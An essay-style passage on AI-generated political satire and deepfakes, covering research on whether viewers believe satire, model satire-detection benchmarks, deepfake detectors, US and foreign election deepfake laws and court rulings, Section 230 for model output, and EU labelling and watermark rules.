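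A drawing can't pass for camera footage, but the evidence on drawn style comes mostly from people who make the material. Daepp and colleagues found that creators sometimes used labels to make the use of AI obvious, but more often relied on a cartoonish or hyperrealistic look.

Garrett and his colleagues blamed the news-like format for some of the confusion, because satirical sites copy the tone and appearance of real news sites. Written articles also lack signals such as the audience's laughter on a comedy show. This explanation is sensible, but their survey couldn't test it because it presented every claim without the format.

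The cue about known views is better supported, though it doesn't always work as expected. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the fake Warren scandals, and some qualitative evidence suggests that viewers doubt a deepfake whose arguments conflict with the politician's earlier positions. Yet Poulsen and colleagues found that people were less ready to accept a claim that helped their own side when it came from satire than from another kind of falsehood. Perhaps the exaggeration survived the rewriting and made some claims seem too good to be true.

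Audio deserves particular care because listeners may not consider that it could be fake. In March 2024 the presenter Jonny Gould posted what he said was a recording of Sudan's military leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators at Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the replies and found that only 10.3% mentioned the use of AI. Most commenters distrusted the post, but mainly because it conflicted with their politics, and some believed the recording while rejecting Gould's account of it. Comments on a single post are a poor sample of the public, but they make it risky to assume that listeners will recognise a muffled phone call from Alder as fake by its sound.

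### How a joke loses its frame

Satire often first appears with a comedy account's name, a caption and a label, and resharing can remove all of them. Someone who repeats the claim in their own words may also remove the joke, much as the researchers did with the headline about Ocasio-Cortez.

In 2018 BuzzFeed published a deepfake of Barack Obama in which the comedian Jordan Peele eventually reveals that he is providing the voice. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested how people respond to the video without that reveal. They showed each of 2,005 participants one of three cuts (Chadwick 2020, *New article*). Removing the reveal didn't measurably mislead people, but it left many unsure whether the video was real. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

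So a joke that loses its frame doesn't always deceive people, though causing doubt is harmful too. The experiment imitated a real case with a much worse result. A staged kidnapping, filmed for a child-safety campaign in Pakistan, spread in India without the ending that explained it, and viewers took it for footage of a crime. The film wasn't satire, but a parody can be misread in the same way if its only absurd line comes at the end and is cut off.

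Popularity seems to make the problem worse. Poulsen and colleagues found that people were generally more sceptical of claims from satire than of other falsehoods, but that this difference disappeared once a story had around 50,000 likes, shares and comments on Facebook. They couldn't tell whether wide sharing makes a claim seem true or people share the more believable jokes more widely. All the stories in the survey were already popular, so it provides little evidence about jokes that reach only a few people.

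The people who share content may also be poor judges of it. The main result of *Sure Enough to Share?* is that people who were overconfident about telling AI video from real footage were more inclined to share it. This is a correlation based on what people said they would do, and the clips weren't political.

Nobody seems to have counted how often a political joke gets separated from the context that shows it is a joke. The available surveys measure belief at one moment and don't track a piece as people repost it. A company therefore can't reliably estimate the risk, so the cautious choice is still for its model to ignore captions. Labels drawn into the picture may help more, but people can crop those out too.

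### How well models recognise satire

A model has to understand a joke before it can judge whether viewers will understand it. The best current models are good at this when they can read a whole article. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) asked models to identify what a satirical news story was mocking and explain how the satire worked, in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*. On 100 stories from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satire site, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5 for naming the target, and almost 5 for the explanation.

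Four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored only about 2 for the target. They often restated the article's invented people and events as fact, which is the error a satire rule needs to avoid. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the scoring, and humans checked only 50 answers, so the near-perfect marks may be slightly too high. Every article was satire, so the test couldn't show whether a model would also mistake real news for satire.

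Models do much worse with single sentences. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) took sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news sites, replaced the names with tags and translated parts of each sentence into another language. On the version that human experts had checked, GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 55 and 61 on a scale that penalizes both missed satire and false alarms, where random guessing would score roughly 50. The newer models did no better than GPT-5.

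That test is unusually hard, and its 391 items are variants of at most 50 original sentences. On the larger set of ordinary Romanian sentences, the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Luna scored 71 and 68. The low scores are still informative, because a line copied out of a parody is roughly like the test items, a sentence without names or context. GPT-5 mini also labelled more than a quarter of the factual mixed-language sentences as satire. A system that allows whatever it labels as satire would let deceptive pieces through if it made mistakes of that kind.

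*WISE* (2025) describes a dataset that comes closer to the distinction a company needs, containing 203 satirical articles and 283 fake ones on politics. Earlier classifiers sorted them correctly about 75–80% of the time. Gupta and colleagues warn that text classifiers trained on such data learned shortcuts from the writing style rather than the joke's content. A forger could exploit those shortcuts by imitating The Onion's style.

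There is less evidence on pictures, and it is older. Gupta and colleagues cite YesBut, a 2024 benchmark by Abhilash Nandy and others, on which models that read both images and text scored below 60% at explaining satirical memes. Models have improved much since then, so the figure is weak evidence of how well current ones can handle an Alder cartoon.

Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that a model can predict which jokes people will believe. GPT-5.6 can explain why a Betoota story is funny, and a good model would probably also identify the Bee's claims about Omar as satire, but plenty of Republicans believed those claims. Deception may even be harder for a model to detect in its own work, because the conversation already shows that the piece is a joke.

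### What deepfake detectors measure

A company might hope to avoid this difficult prediction by using a deepfake detector. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, the Purdue collection that Wack and colleagues also used. Unlike most test sets, the database consists of material that had spread on social media, much of it compressed and low-resolution.

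The researchers mainly measured how often a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real item, so guessing scores 50%. The best university detectors reached about 75% for images and 74% for videos, while GPT-5 reached 97% and 85%. But when GPT-5 had to label each item real or fake, it labeled 18% of the fake images and 37% of the fake videos as real. Reality Defender, a commercial tool, classified almost 94% of images correctly. None of the three commercial tools tested on video beat a program that called everything fake, which does well because more than four-fifths of the videos were fake. These tests date from September 2025, and newer tools may do better.

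Better detection wouldn't solve the satire problem, because a detector could label every item in the database correctly without being able to tell which ones fooled people. Under the labelling instructions, memes, cartoons and simple Photoshop edits counted as "fake", along with realistic deepfakes. A detector therefore scores the same for flagging an obvious cartoon as for flagging a forged depiction of an arrest. According to Wack and colleagues, the database also includes deepfakes that people made to teach viewers about deepfakes.

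A model that has just drawn Alder asleep at a budget hearing has to predict whether people will think she really fell asleep. A detector doesn't help with that, since it only checks whether the picture is synthetic, which is already known. A detector is more useful when a user uploads a photo of Alder taking an envelope of cash and asks for a news report about it, because evidence that the photo is synthetic is a good reason not to report it as fact. But passing the detector proves little, because a genuine photo can also deceive people. A photo of Alder blinking at the hearing would do so if its caption said she slept through it.

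## Following the election deepfake laws

A generative model has to predict whether people will believe a fake. American states have tried to settle much the same question by law, and satirists have sued several of them. The laws matter to AI companies because their users can break them. The judges' objections are also useful because many apply equally to badly written company rules.

By the end of 2025, the advocacy group Public Citizen had counted 28 states with laws on deepfakes in elections. A count for late 2026 depends partly on whether it includes laws that judges have blocked but legislatures haven't repealed. No federal rule fills the gaps. Shapanka wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that the state laws show no consensus either, and that campaigns and AI developers have to work with outdated rules written for other problems.

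### How a typical law works

Suppose Governor Alder is running for reelection and somebody posts the phone recording in which her cloned voice promises the road-repair money to a donor. Under a typical law, a prosecutor would have to show that the recording fits the definition of deceptive media and that the person posted it within a set period before the vote and with a particular state of mind. The person could usually escape liability by adding a disclaimer, and in some states by showing that the recording was satire.

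The definitions mostly use the reasonable-viewer test. Under Minnesota's statute, quoted in a federal appeals court opinion (Colloton, 2026), a deepfake must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it" shows something the person really said or did. It must also depend substantially on technical means, which excludes human impressionists. Hawaii's definition covered anything made with "digital technology", so a photo edited by hand in Photoshop would count.

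The other parts vary more.

| Law | Period covered | State of mind | What a label does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | 120 days before an election, plus 60 days after for some content | Knowing, with malice | Permits satire, and candidates' fakes of themselves | Blocked for the people who sued |
| Minnesota | 90 days before an election or a nominating convention | Knows it is a deepfake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the vote | No separate exception | In force |
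| Hawaii, Act 191 | February of an election year until the general election | Reckless | Permits the piece | Blocked |
| Montana | 60 days before an election | Intends to injure a reputation or otherwise deceive a voter | Permits the ad | Blocked for one political committee and its organiser |

Like the actual malice standard, the intent requirements protect little satire, because cartoonists know their scenes are invented and often want a candidate to lose votes. Only the definition of a deepfake protects them, so their liability depends heavily on how a prosecutor or judge imagines the reasonable viewer.

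### The Harris parody ad

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted one titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. In it, an imitation of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and says she has spent four years learning from "the ultimate deep state puppet". The fake Harris also says that anyone who criticises her is both sexist and racist, a line quoted in *Kohls v. Bonta* by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

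Kohls had roughly 80,000 followers on X, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Elon Musk shared the video the same day without calling it a parody, and his post got more than 100 million views. Two days later, California Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an "ad" like this one should be illegal. On September 17 he signed two bills on the subject, and Kohls sued within minutes.

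AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing, with malice, election material that showed a candidate doing or saying something they hadn't, if a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record and it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law also covered some fakes of election officials, voting machines and ballots. Anyone who received such material could sue for damages. Satirists could post it only with a label that stayed on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any other text. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, legislators coordinated with Newsom's office to remove a plain exception for satire from the bill.

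AB 2655 required large platforms to take down candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025). X Corp., the video platform Rumble and the Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges, and the court combined the cases.

On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked nearly all of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He left in place only a rule requiring spoken disclosures in audio recordings, which he thought reasonable on its face. He struck down that rule too in his final judgment the following August.

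### Why the judge rejected AB 2839

American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (August 29, 2025), Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. He mentioned the January 2024 robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to skip the state's presidential primary.

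The law failed because California hadn't shown that less restrictive alternatives would be inadequate. Mendez thought the state could rely on existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement, or on fact-checking and public education. The plaintiffs' expert also pointed to Grok and to Community Notes, the system through which X's users add corrections to posts.

Some of these alternatives are better than others. A defamation suit won't help Alder before election day, and copyright protects the owner of the footage, who may not be the person in it. But the burden of proof was on California, and the state had started with the most restrictive option.

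Mendez also objected that AB 2839 punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not flattering ones. Under such a law, someone could sue over a fake of Alder insulting a voter but not over the flood picture, the same mistake a filter for attacks on politicians makes.

The law's labelling requirement for satire did not save it. The label would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video, and Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". In October he had suggested that a narrower labelling rule might be constitutional. California later proposed that he strike down only the font-size requirement and keep the rest. He refused, because if he struck down the ban but kept the labelling rule, the law would require labels on satire but not on deceptive fakes.

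Mendez's last objection, that the law was vague, is the most instructive for anyone writing a rule. California had argued earlier in the case that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real, but at the final hearing its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered that video. If the state couldn't say whether its law applied to the most famous example, Kohls could hardly have known. Mendez added that a fake of a candidate calling for open borders might lose her some voters and win her others, so people can't reliably predict what will "harm" a campaign.

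Mendez is less convincing in deciding that AB 2839 covered the plaintiffs' videos partly because ordinary people had mistaken them for real. In the case about the jailed six-year-old, the Texas Supreme Court had given no weight to the fact that some readers believed the satire. Under that approach, the Harris ad might have fallen outside the definition. But satirists would still have had to guess how a court would view their work.

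The order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 only against Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a third satirist. Other people can still cite Mendez's reasoning.

### A different reason for blocking AB 2655

A court struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, a ground unrelated to satire. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posted. Goldman had predicted the problem in 2024 in *Court Enjoins California’s Anti-“Political Deepfakes” Law (AB 2839) Because It’s Unconstitutional Censorship*. Although AB 2655 allowed only injunctions against platforms, not damages, he argued that Section 230 bars any remedy based on other people's content.

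Mendez agreed. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars California from enforcing the law against X and Rumble, but he didn't decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. Only the AB 2839 judgment found a free speech violation, though people sometimes cite the two together as proof that deepfake laws violate free speech.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on September 19, 2025. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and its opponents answered in March. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the answer defends the Section 230 ruling on AB 2655 and adds free-speech arguments against the same law. The court could therefore decide the appeal without ruling on parody.

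### The same video in Minnesota

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had reshared the Harris video. One of the state's experts on AI and misinformation had used a chatbot on his written testimony, which cited articles that didn't exist. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the testimony.

Kohls still lost, because federal courts hear a challenge only from somebody with "standing", which here meant somebody the law plausibly threatened. Provinzino decided that the law didn't cover his video, because he had labelled it a parody and it wouldn't deceive anyone. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and nearby states, agreed, but it found that Franson did have standing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the judges' finding that she had reshared the video "without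 any accompanying label or disclaimer", so a reasonable person could have believed it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that she had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, and the judges thought the delay was reason enough to refuse one.

So the same video was probably lawful when posted from Kohls's account and possibly criminal when posted from Franson's. In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) complained that the word "parody" appears only in the video's title. That is a good argument for the satirist, because a law that depends on titles puts everyone who shares a joke at risk. A model can't rely on the title either, since Musk posted the video without the word "PARODY" within a day.

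X separately challenged the Minnesota law. In December 2025 Provinzino dismissed X's Section 230 claim, again for lack of standing, because the law applies only to people who share a deepfake knowingly and intend to hurt a candidate or influence an election. X's lawyer conceded that the company hadn't shown it had ever done so, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X's free-speech claim survived, but FindLaw described it as on hold. The Eighth Circuit denied Kohls and Franson a rehearing, and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* says their case is waiting for possible coordination with X's.

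Minnesota can therefore still enforce its law, but the rulings in its favour are about who may sue and when. No court has decided that the law is constitutional.

### Hawaii, Montana and New Mexico

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election media during most of an election year. The Babylon Bee challenged it together with Dawn O'Brien, who has about 7,500 followers on Facebook and opposed the state's Democratic governor, Josh Green. She wanted to post an AI-made picture of Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels" and another of Donald Trump endorsing him.

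The state argued that the law didn't cover this kind of material, but never promised not to prosecute. Judge Shanlyn Park ruled against the state on January 30, 2026, three days before the restrictions were due to start again. Her reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) was much like Mendez's. She found that Hawaii had a compelling interest but hadn't used the least restrictive means, and that the required label would change what satirists were trying to say. The label had to run for the whole video in letters as large as any other text, and an altered clip also had to cite the original.

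Act 191 was more even-handed on paper than California's law because it applied to flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. But candidates don't sue over fakes that help them, so Park expected the state and its candidates to use the law only against critics. A company that acts mainly on complaints from politicians will have the same bias, even if its written rule is neutral. Park permanently blocked the law, and *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) approves of her decision.

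Under a deception rule, a model could draw O'Brien's sign, because no governor would make such a confession. A well-informed voter might find a realistic photograph of Trump endorsing a Democrat absurd, but other voters would wonder what deal the two men had made. The model should ask for something sillier, perhaps an endorsement printed on a novelty cheque made out to "Anyone But Me". O'Brien's constitutional right to post the plain version doesn't mean that many viewers would have recognised it as a joke.

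Montana's case concerned ordinary campaign material. The state's law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated ads that run within 60 days of an election and depict a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either, or otherwise to deceive a voter, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, coordinates advertising for a political committee called Accountability in State Government. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported that the state's campaign regulator had already acted on complaints during the primary, which gave Bartel good reason to fear more.

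On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee. The injunction is preliminary, and other campaigns in Montana can't rely on it. The judge's concern about the law's wording is understandable. Most attack ads, including truthful ones, are meant to injure a reputation, so a campaign that used AI to draw Alder as an ostrich with its head in a pothole would presumably have needed a disclaimer, even though the picture wouldn't have deceived anybody.

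Opponents of New Mexico's law also sued, in August 2026. The law, which the legislature passed in 2024, requires disclaimers on campaign ads that contain deceptive AI-made media and makes it a crime to distribute such media to mislead voters.

### Whether anyone can correct a fake in time

The states' best argument is that voters may not hear a reply to a deepfake before they vote. Judges usually say that the remedy for false speech is more speech, which assumes that the reply reaches people in time. California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. Hawaii's experts said that deepfakes can confuse voters, make some less likely to vote and lead people to dismiss real evidence.

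Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss buying votes. The country's pre-election silence made it harder for news organisations and politicians to respond. His party came second. Nobody has shown that the recording decided the result, but the chance to sue after the election seems an inadequate remedy.

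Satirists respond that the people who enforce these laws are often the people being mocked, or their allies. The video Newsom said he wanted to make illegal mocked his party's candidate for president. A satirist who faces damages or a criminal charge will often drop the joke even if a court would eventually protect it, and O'Brien said she would do so. Requiring a joke to carry a government-approved explanation in very large letters also spoils most of the humor.

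The argument about time is convincing for a fake released on the eve of an election, but the laws covered far longer periods. Kohls posted his video 102 days before the vote, inside California's 120-day window. Newsom answered it within two days, which left more than three months to correct any remaining confusion. Hawaii's restrictions lasted about nine months. A law limited to the last few days, and to realistic forgeries of events such as a candidate's withdrawal, would fit the argument much better, though these cases don't show whether courts would uphold it.

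A company faces less of a trade-off here because it doesn't have to choose a period. A fake video of Alder resigning deceives people in March as well as in November. A model also can't predict when a user will post its output, so a rule that tightened 90 days before an election would do little to stop a forger who made the video 91 days before and saved it. The election date could still help a company decide borderline requests, or how many people should be on call to review complaints.

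### Lies about how to vote

Judges have been more willing to let governments ban false statements about voting itself. In the August 2025 order, Mendez suggested that California could limit AB 2839 to demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or to falsehoods that actually cause coercion, intimidation or interference with voters. He also suggested allowing only candidates who had been harmed to sue.

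The Supreme Court made a similar point in a footnote to *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), a case about political clothing at polling places. It said it didn't doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The footnote isn't a holding, but lower courts take such remarks seriously.

Such a ban is narrower because it covers facts that are easy to check, such as when the polls close, rather than matters of opinion, such as whether Alder has ruined the roads. Hardly anybody needs to lie about such facts to make a political point.

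A ban on false voting instructions can still apply to jokes. In 2016 Douglass Mackey, a far-right social media personality, posted images styled like Hillary Clinton ads that told her supporters to "avoid the line" and vote by text message. Thousands of people texted the number shown. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring against voting rights, but an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. The court didn't need to decide whether the First Amendment protected the images.

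A model should refuse to make Mackey's images, however sincerely the user calls them a joke. The instructions look like real ones, and someone who believes them loses a vote. It should be careful even with the old joke that one party votes on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday. A parody in which Alder announces that voters may cast ballots only by throwing them into a pothole is fine, because nobody would follow the instruction. (If anyone did, the ballots would at least be doing something for the road.)

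### South Korea's broader ban

South Korea has gone much further than any American state. Since January 2024, Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act has banned realistic AI-made sound, images or video in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. The ban covers anyone who makes, edits or posts such material. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, about $35,000. Before the 90 days begin, campaigners may use such material if they label it as AI-made.

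The ban covers material that people would find hard to distinguish from reality, so it doesn't cover a plain cartoon. In the 90 days before an election, it applies even if the material is labeled and the candidate consents. In South Korea's 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign ran "AI Yoon", a lifelike avatar that answered voters' questions with jokes. Although everyone knew what it was, a campaign couldn't use it during those 90 days today.

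Election officials can apply the Korean rule without deciding whether a piece is funny or whom it hurts, and it treats flattering fakes like any others. It avoids two of the faults that Mendez found in AB 2839 by prohibiting realistic satire along with forgery whenever the satire counts as campaigning. The Harris parody would probably violate the rule, since the imitation of her voice was good and only the words showed that it was a parody.

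The rule still leaves satirists drawings, text and human impressionists, as its supporters can fairly point out, and in a country with short campaigns the loss may seem tolerable. But it is written as if a convincing voice were enough to make viewers believe what they hear, and the best satire in the American cases depends on a convincing voice saying something ridiculous. A court applying the First Amendment would almost certainly reject the rule. The EU's approach is milder and relies mainly on a duty to disclose deepfakes.

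A company that offers a video model in South Korea has to take the ban seriously because it covers making a fake as well as publishing one. The sensible response is to use a stricter setting there during the 90 days and tell users which law applies. Applying the Korean rule worldwide would be simpler, but it would deny Americans satire that their courts have repeatedly protected.

### What a company may still refuse

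The First Amendment limits governments. When Mendez ruled that California couldn't punish Kohls, he didn't give Kohls a right to have OpenAI or Google make his next video. A company may refuse a piece that the state couldn't ban, just as a newspaper may turn down a cartoon.

Users and companies both misapply election deepfake laws. A user may say that a court has ruled parody deepfakes legal. That is roughly true in California, but it doesn't oblige a model to make them. A company may say that it refuses political parody because of election law. This is usually a poor excuse, because most of these laws target people who distribute deceptive media, and Hawaii's Act 191 exempted developers of the technology used to make it. If the company has decided that the risk isn't worth taking, its model should say the refusal is company policy.

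Companies are free to refuse requests, but not every refusal is wise. Most of what the judges disliked about these laws would be just as harmful in a company's policy. A mandatory label as large as the largest text would ruin a visual joke whether a law or a company required it. If a company's own staff can't agree on whether its policy covers the Harris video, users can't be expected to know either.

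The company should therefore decide that case before it publishes a rule. Under a deception rule, a model could reasonably write the Harris script, because its words make the joke clear. It is harder to decide whether the model should perform the script in a clone of her voice. OpenAI's ban on cloned voices would stop ChatGPT from doing so, and a company without such a ban should at least make sure that every ten seconds or so of audio contains a line that gives the joke away.

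A company should be stricter than the courts about deceptive speech. Judges worry about giving the government power to decide what is true, which is a strong reason to tolerate some deception. That worry is weaker when one company among several declines to make a realistic recording of a candidate quitting, because the user can still make the claim in their own words or go elsewhere. The worry grows if every large company adopts the same rule, which is a reason to keep refusals narrow.

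### Section 230 and a model's own output

Section 230 protected X and Rumble because Kohls and other users had made the videos. It is much less clear whether the law would protect a company whose model made one.

The statute shields a service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. If OpenAI's model is partly responsible for creating a fake of Alder, OpenAI is also a provider of that content, and the shield doesn't apply. If only the user is responsible, OpenAI looks more like a host.

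Courts have often asked whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The Ninth Circuit used that test in 2008 against Roommates.com, a website that required people to answer discriminatory questions about whom they would live with. The court distinguished those questions from a blank box where users could write whatever they liked.

The result of applying the test to a model would probably depend on the request. If a user pastes in a finished resignation letter and asks the model to correct the spelling, the lie is entirely the user's, and the company has a decent argument for protection. If a user asks for "something that would finish Alder off" and the model invents the donor, the phone call and the sum, the company has hardly any argument, because its model wrote the accusation. The picture of Alder asleep at the budget hearing falls between these cases,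 because the user supplied the event but the model added the lighting, the press-gallery angle and the drooping head that make it believable.

Supporters of Section 230 protection for generative AI argue that a model is a tool that responds to prompts, and that without the protection companies would refuse any risky request, including satire. Critics reply that Congress wrote the law in 1996 to protect services that carry other people's words, and that a generative model composes new ones. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the lawmakers who wrote Section 230, have said that it shouldn't cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, though remarks at oral argument aren't binding. The critics have the better reading of the text, at least when the model itself supplies the false claim.

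OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 when the radio host Mark Walters sued it because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an accused embezzler. The company won in a Georgia court in 2025, partly because the journalist who got the answer had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the answer. So a company can escape liability without Section 230 if a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the output as fact. That defense would be much harder to make for a realistic video of a bribe, shared with people who never saw any warning.

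The question can be even harder when the platform and the image generator share an owner. X hosts pictures that users make with Grok, a model from its sister company xAI. If Grok makes a fake of Alder and a user posts it on X, X may be protected from liability for hosting the picture while xAI has no protection for making it. A plaintiff would presumably sue xAI.

States have also begun to regulate the makers of AI tools directly. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against AI technology that creates sexual images of people, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026). A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) called the law unusual because it targets the technology provider, and thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California because political speech gets more protection than intimate images. A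 state imposing similar duties for election deepfakes would have to overcome both the First Amendment and any Section 230 defence.

Until courts settle the matter, a developer shouldn't rely on the legal shield when deciding what its model may make. It should be most careful about accusations the model invents, because its protection is weakest there and the user may not know the claims are false. If a user asks for a satirical news story about Alder and her paving contractor, the model can have the contractor fill the potholes with unsold copies of her memoir, but it shouldn't add a plausible bribery allegation that the user didn't ask for.

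## Deciding when a label is enough

Besides refusing a request or filling it without comment, a model can make the piece and label it as artificial. An American judge objected that a compulsory label would ruin the joke in a parody, but the EU now requires labels on many deepfakes, and AI companies add marks that viewers can't see. A label helps only if it is still attached when someone sees the piece and that person notices it. Even then, "made with AI" may not tell them what they need to know about Governor Alder.

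### Visible labels, metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a word or icon on a picture, and the audio equivalent is a spoken sentence. People can notice both without special tools. A visible label survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture, but anyone can crop it out if it sits in a corner. A spoken warning at the start of a recording is lost when somebody shares only the middle.

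Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture. The main standard for it, C2PA, is named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software attaches a cryptographically signed record of where the picture came from, so a checking tool can tell if anyone has altered the record. But a forger can get rid of the record by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without it. Text is even harder to mark this way. Lilian Edwards (2026) points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that copying text from a website into an email removes all the metadata.

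An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes a picture in ways that people can't see but a detector can find, so the mark remains in a screenshot. In text, the generator slightly favours some words over others that would do equally well, and a detector looks for that pattern over a long passage. Heavy rewriting or translation can destroy the pattern. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) treats text under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, as often too short to watermark reliably. A fake letter announcing Alder's resignation could easily be shorter than that.

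| Form of disclosure | Who can detect it | What it usually survives | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible or spoken label | Anyone paying attention | Screenshots, compression, reposting | Cropping, trimming, covering it up |
| C2PA metadata | Anyone with a checking tool | Copying the original file | Screenshots, pasting text elsewhere |
| Invisible watermark, such as SynthID | Anyone with the right detector | Screenshots, light editing | Heavy editing, removal tools, translating text |

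OpenAI combines the last two. It says ChatGPT Images 2.5 adds C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark to its images, including those that other companies' software makes through the API. The watermark should survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. OpenAI acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance". The experts who wrote the EU code reached the same conclusion, and companies that sign it agree to put at least two layers of marking on pictures, audio and video.

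### What provenance data can't show

Provenance data shows where a file came from. If ChatGPT drew the cartoon of Alder cutting the ribbon on a pothole and, because its checks failed, also made a realistic picture of her taking a bribe, both images would carry the same marks. The EU code states that even visible labels exist to inform people that content is artificial, not whether they can trust it. Edwards similarly notes that watermarks don't prove who wrote a text or what the writer intended.

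A missing AI watermark proves just as little, because a genuine photo of Alder blinking at a budget hearing has none, and neither does a fake from an open-source generator whose user has turned the watermark off.

Edwards worries that platforms will start to treat a watermark as a sign that content is deceptive or even untrue. She cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 which found that no major platform was filtering by watermark yet, but she expects it to happen. That would be bad for satire, because a cartoonist who used ChatGPT openly would lose readers, while a forger could avoid the filter by running an unmarked model at home.

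### Who must label a deepfake in the EU

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system. Article 50(2) separately requires "providers", the companies that make these systems, to add machine-readable marks. A television channel that broadcasts a deepfake made with ChatGPT therefore can't rely on OpenAI's invisible watermark, and has to tell viewers that it is AI-generated in a way they can see or hear.

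The duty covers only professional use. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), that includes any activity from which a person regularly earns money. A political campaign and a comedian who makes a living from her video channel both have to label their deepfakes. Someone who posts a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity does not have to label it, nor does a platform that only hosts it. Deployers outside the EU are covered if they can foresee that Europeans will see the deepfake, for example when they post it on the open internet. On paper, this includes an American who makes a living from parody videos.

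The personal exemption has little to do with deception. On the night before a vote, a hobbyist could post a realistic video of Alder resigning without breaching Article 50(4), while a professional comedian has to label something far less harmful. Other laws might well apply to the hobbyist's video.

### What counts as a deepfake, and the lighter duty for satire

The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles real people, things, places or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The maker's intentions don't matter. The European Commission also rejects judging by an average viewer. If a deployer can foresee that children, elderly people or others with little knowledge of AI will see the piece, it may count as a deepfake if it would fool them.

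That standard is stricter than the American one, which assumes a reasonable reader who is "no dullard". It is easier to accept in a labelling rule than in a ban, because the satirist can keep the joke and only has to add a label. The Commission exempts scenes that defy the laws of nature and couldn't mislead anyone, such as an elephant driving a car, so a depiction of Alder riding her dinosaur through the legislature would not need a label.

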